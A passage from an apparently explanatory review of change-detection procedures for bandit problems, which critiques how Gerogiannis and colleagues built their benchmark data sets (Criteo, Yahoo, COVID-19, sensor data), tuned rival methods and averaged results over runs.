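| Criteo advertisements | not stated | 50,000 | a model fitted to the log, with artificial changes |
| Power-plant sensors | 190 | one week | whether pairs of sensors move together |
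| Zozo advertisements | 80 | not stated | whether anyone clicked within a second |

In the 2025 version, the GLR procedure outperformed every rival on these data. The 2026 version adds the GSR test and reports that the procedures either had the best result or were too close to the best to distinguish. The 2025 version also describes tuning that favored the rivals. Gerogiannis and colleagues chose the best values for MASTER's one free setting and for the seven free settings of ADA-OPKB, which needs no advance knowledge of the changes, but used the same formulas throughout for their own procedure.

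Several of these problems are less realistic than their sources suggest. Multiplying the click-through rates by 10 makes changes easier to detect, although Gerogiannis and colleagues list it as a step that increases the difficulty. A rise from 4% to 5% becomes a rise from 40% to 50%, which a CUSUM that knows both rates can detect with about one-seventeenth as many samples. Compressing the log to 50,000 rounds makes detection harder because it shortens the segments.

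Gerogiannis and colleagues replay real clicks from Yahoo, but they alternate between visits from different days to cover more articles, so the click-through rates no longer change in their original order. In the COVID-19 data, each month's results for clinical improvement come before its results for survival, so the success rate may jump within a month even if no treatment has become better or worse.

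Gerogiannis and colleagues take advertisements' features from Criteo's log and add changes at random times. Meng and Wu also take the features from Criteo's log, but add a single change at round 5,000. Their two versions did best in that experiment.

Each result on the nine data sets is an average over 15 runs that all use the same recorded history. Averaging removes much of the randomness from a learner's choices and any simulated rewards, but it cannot show whether the ranking would hold for another week of sensor readings or another set of stocks.
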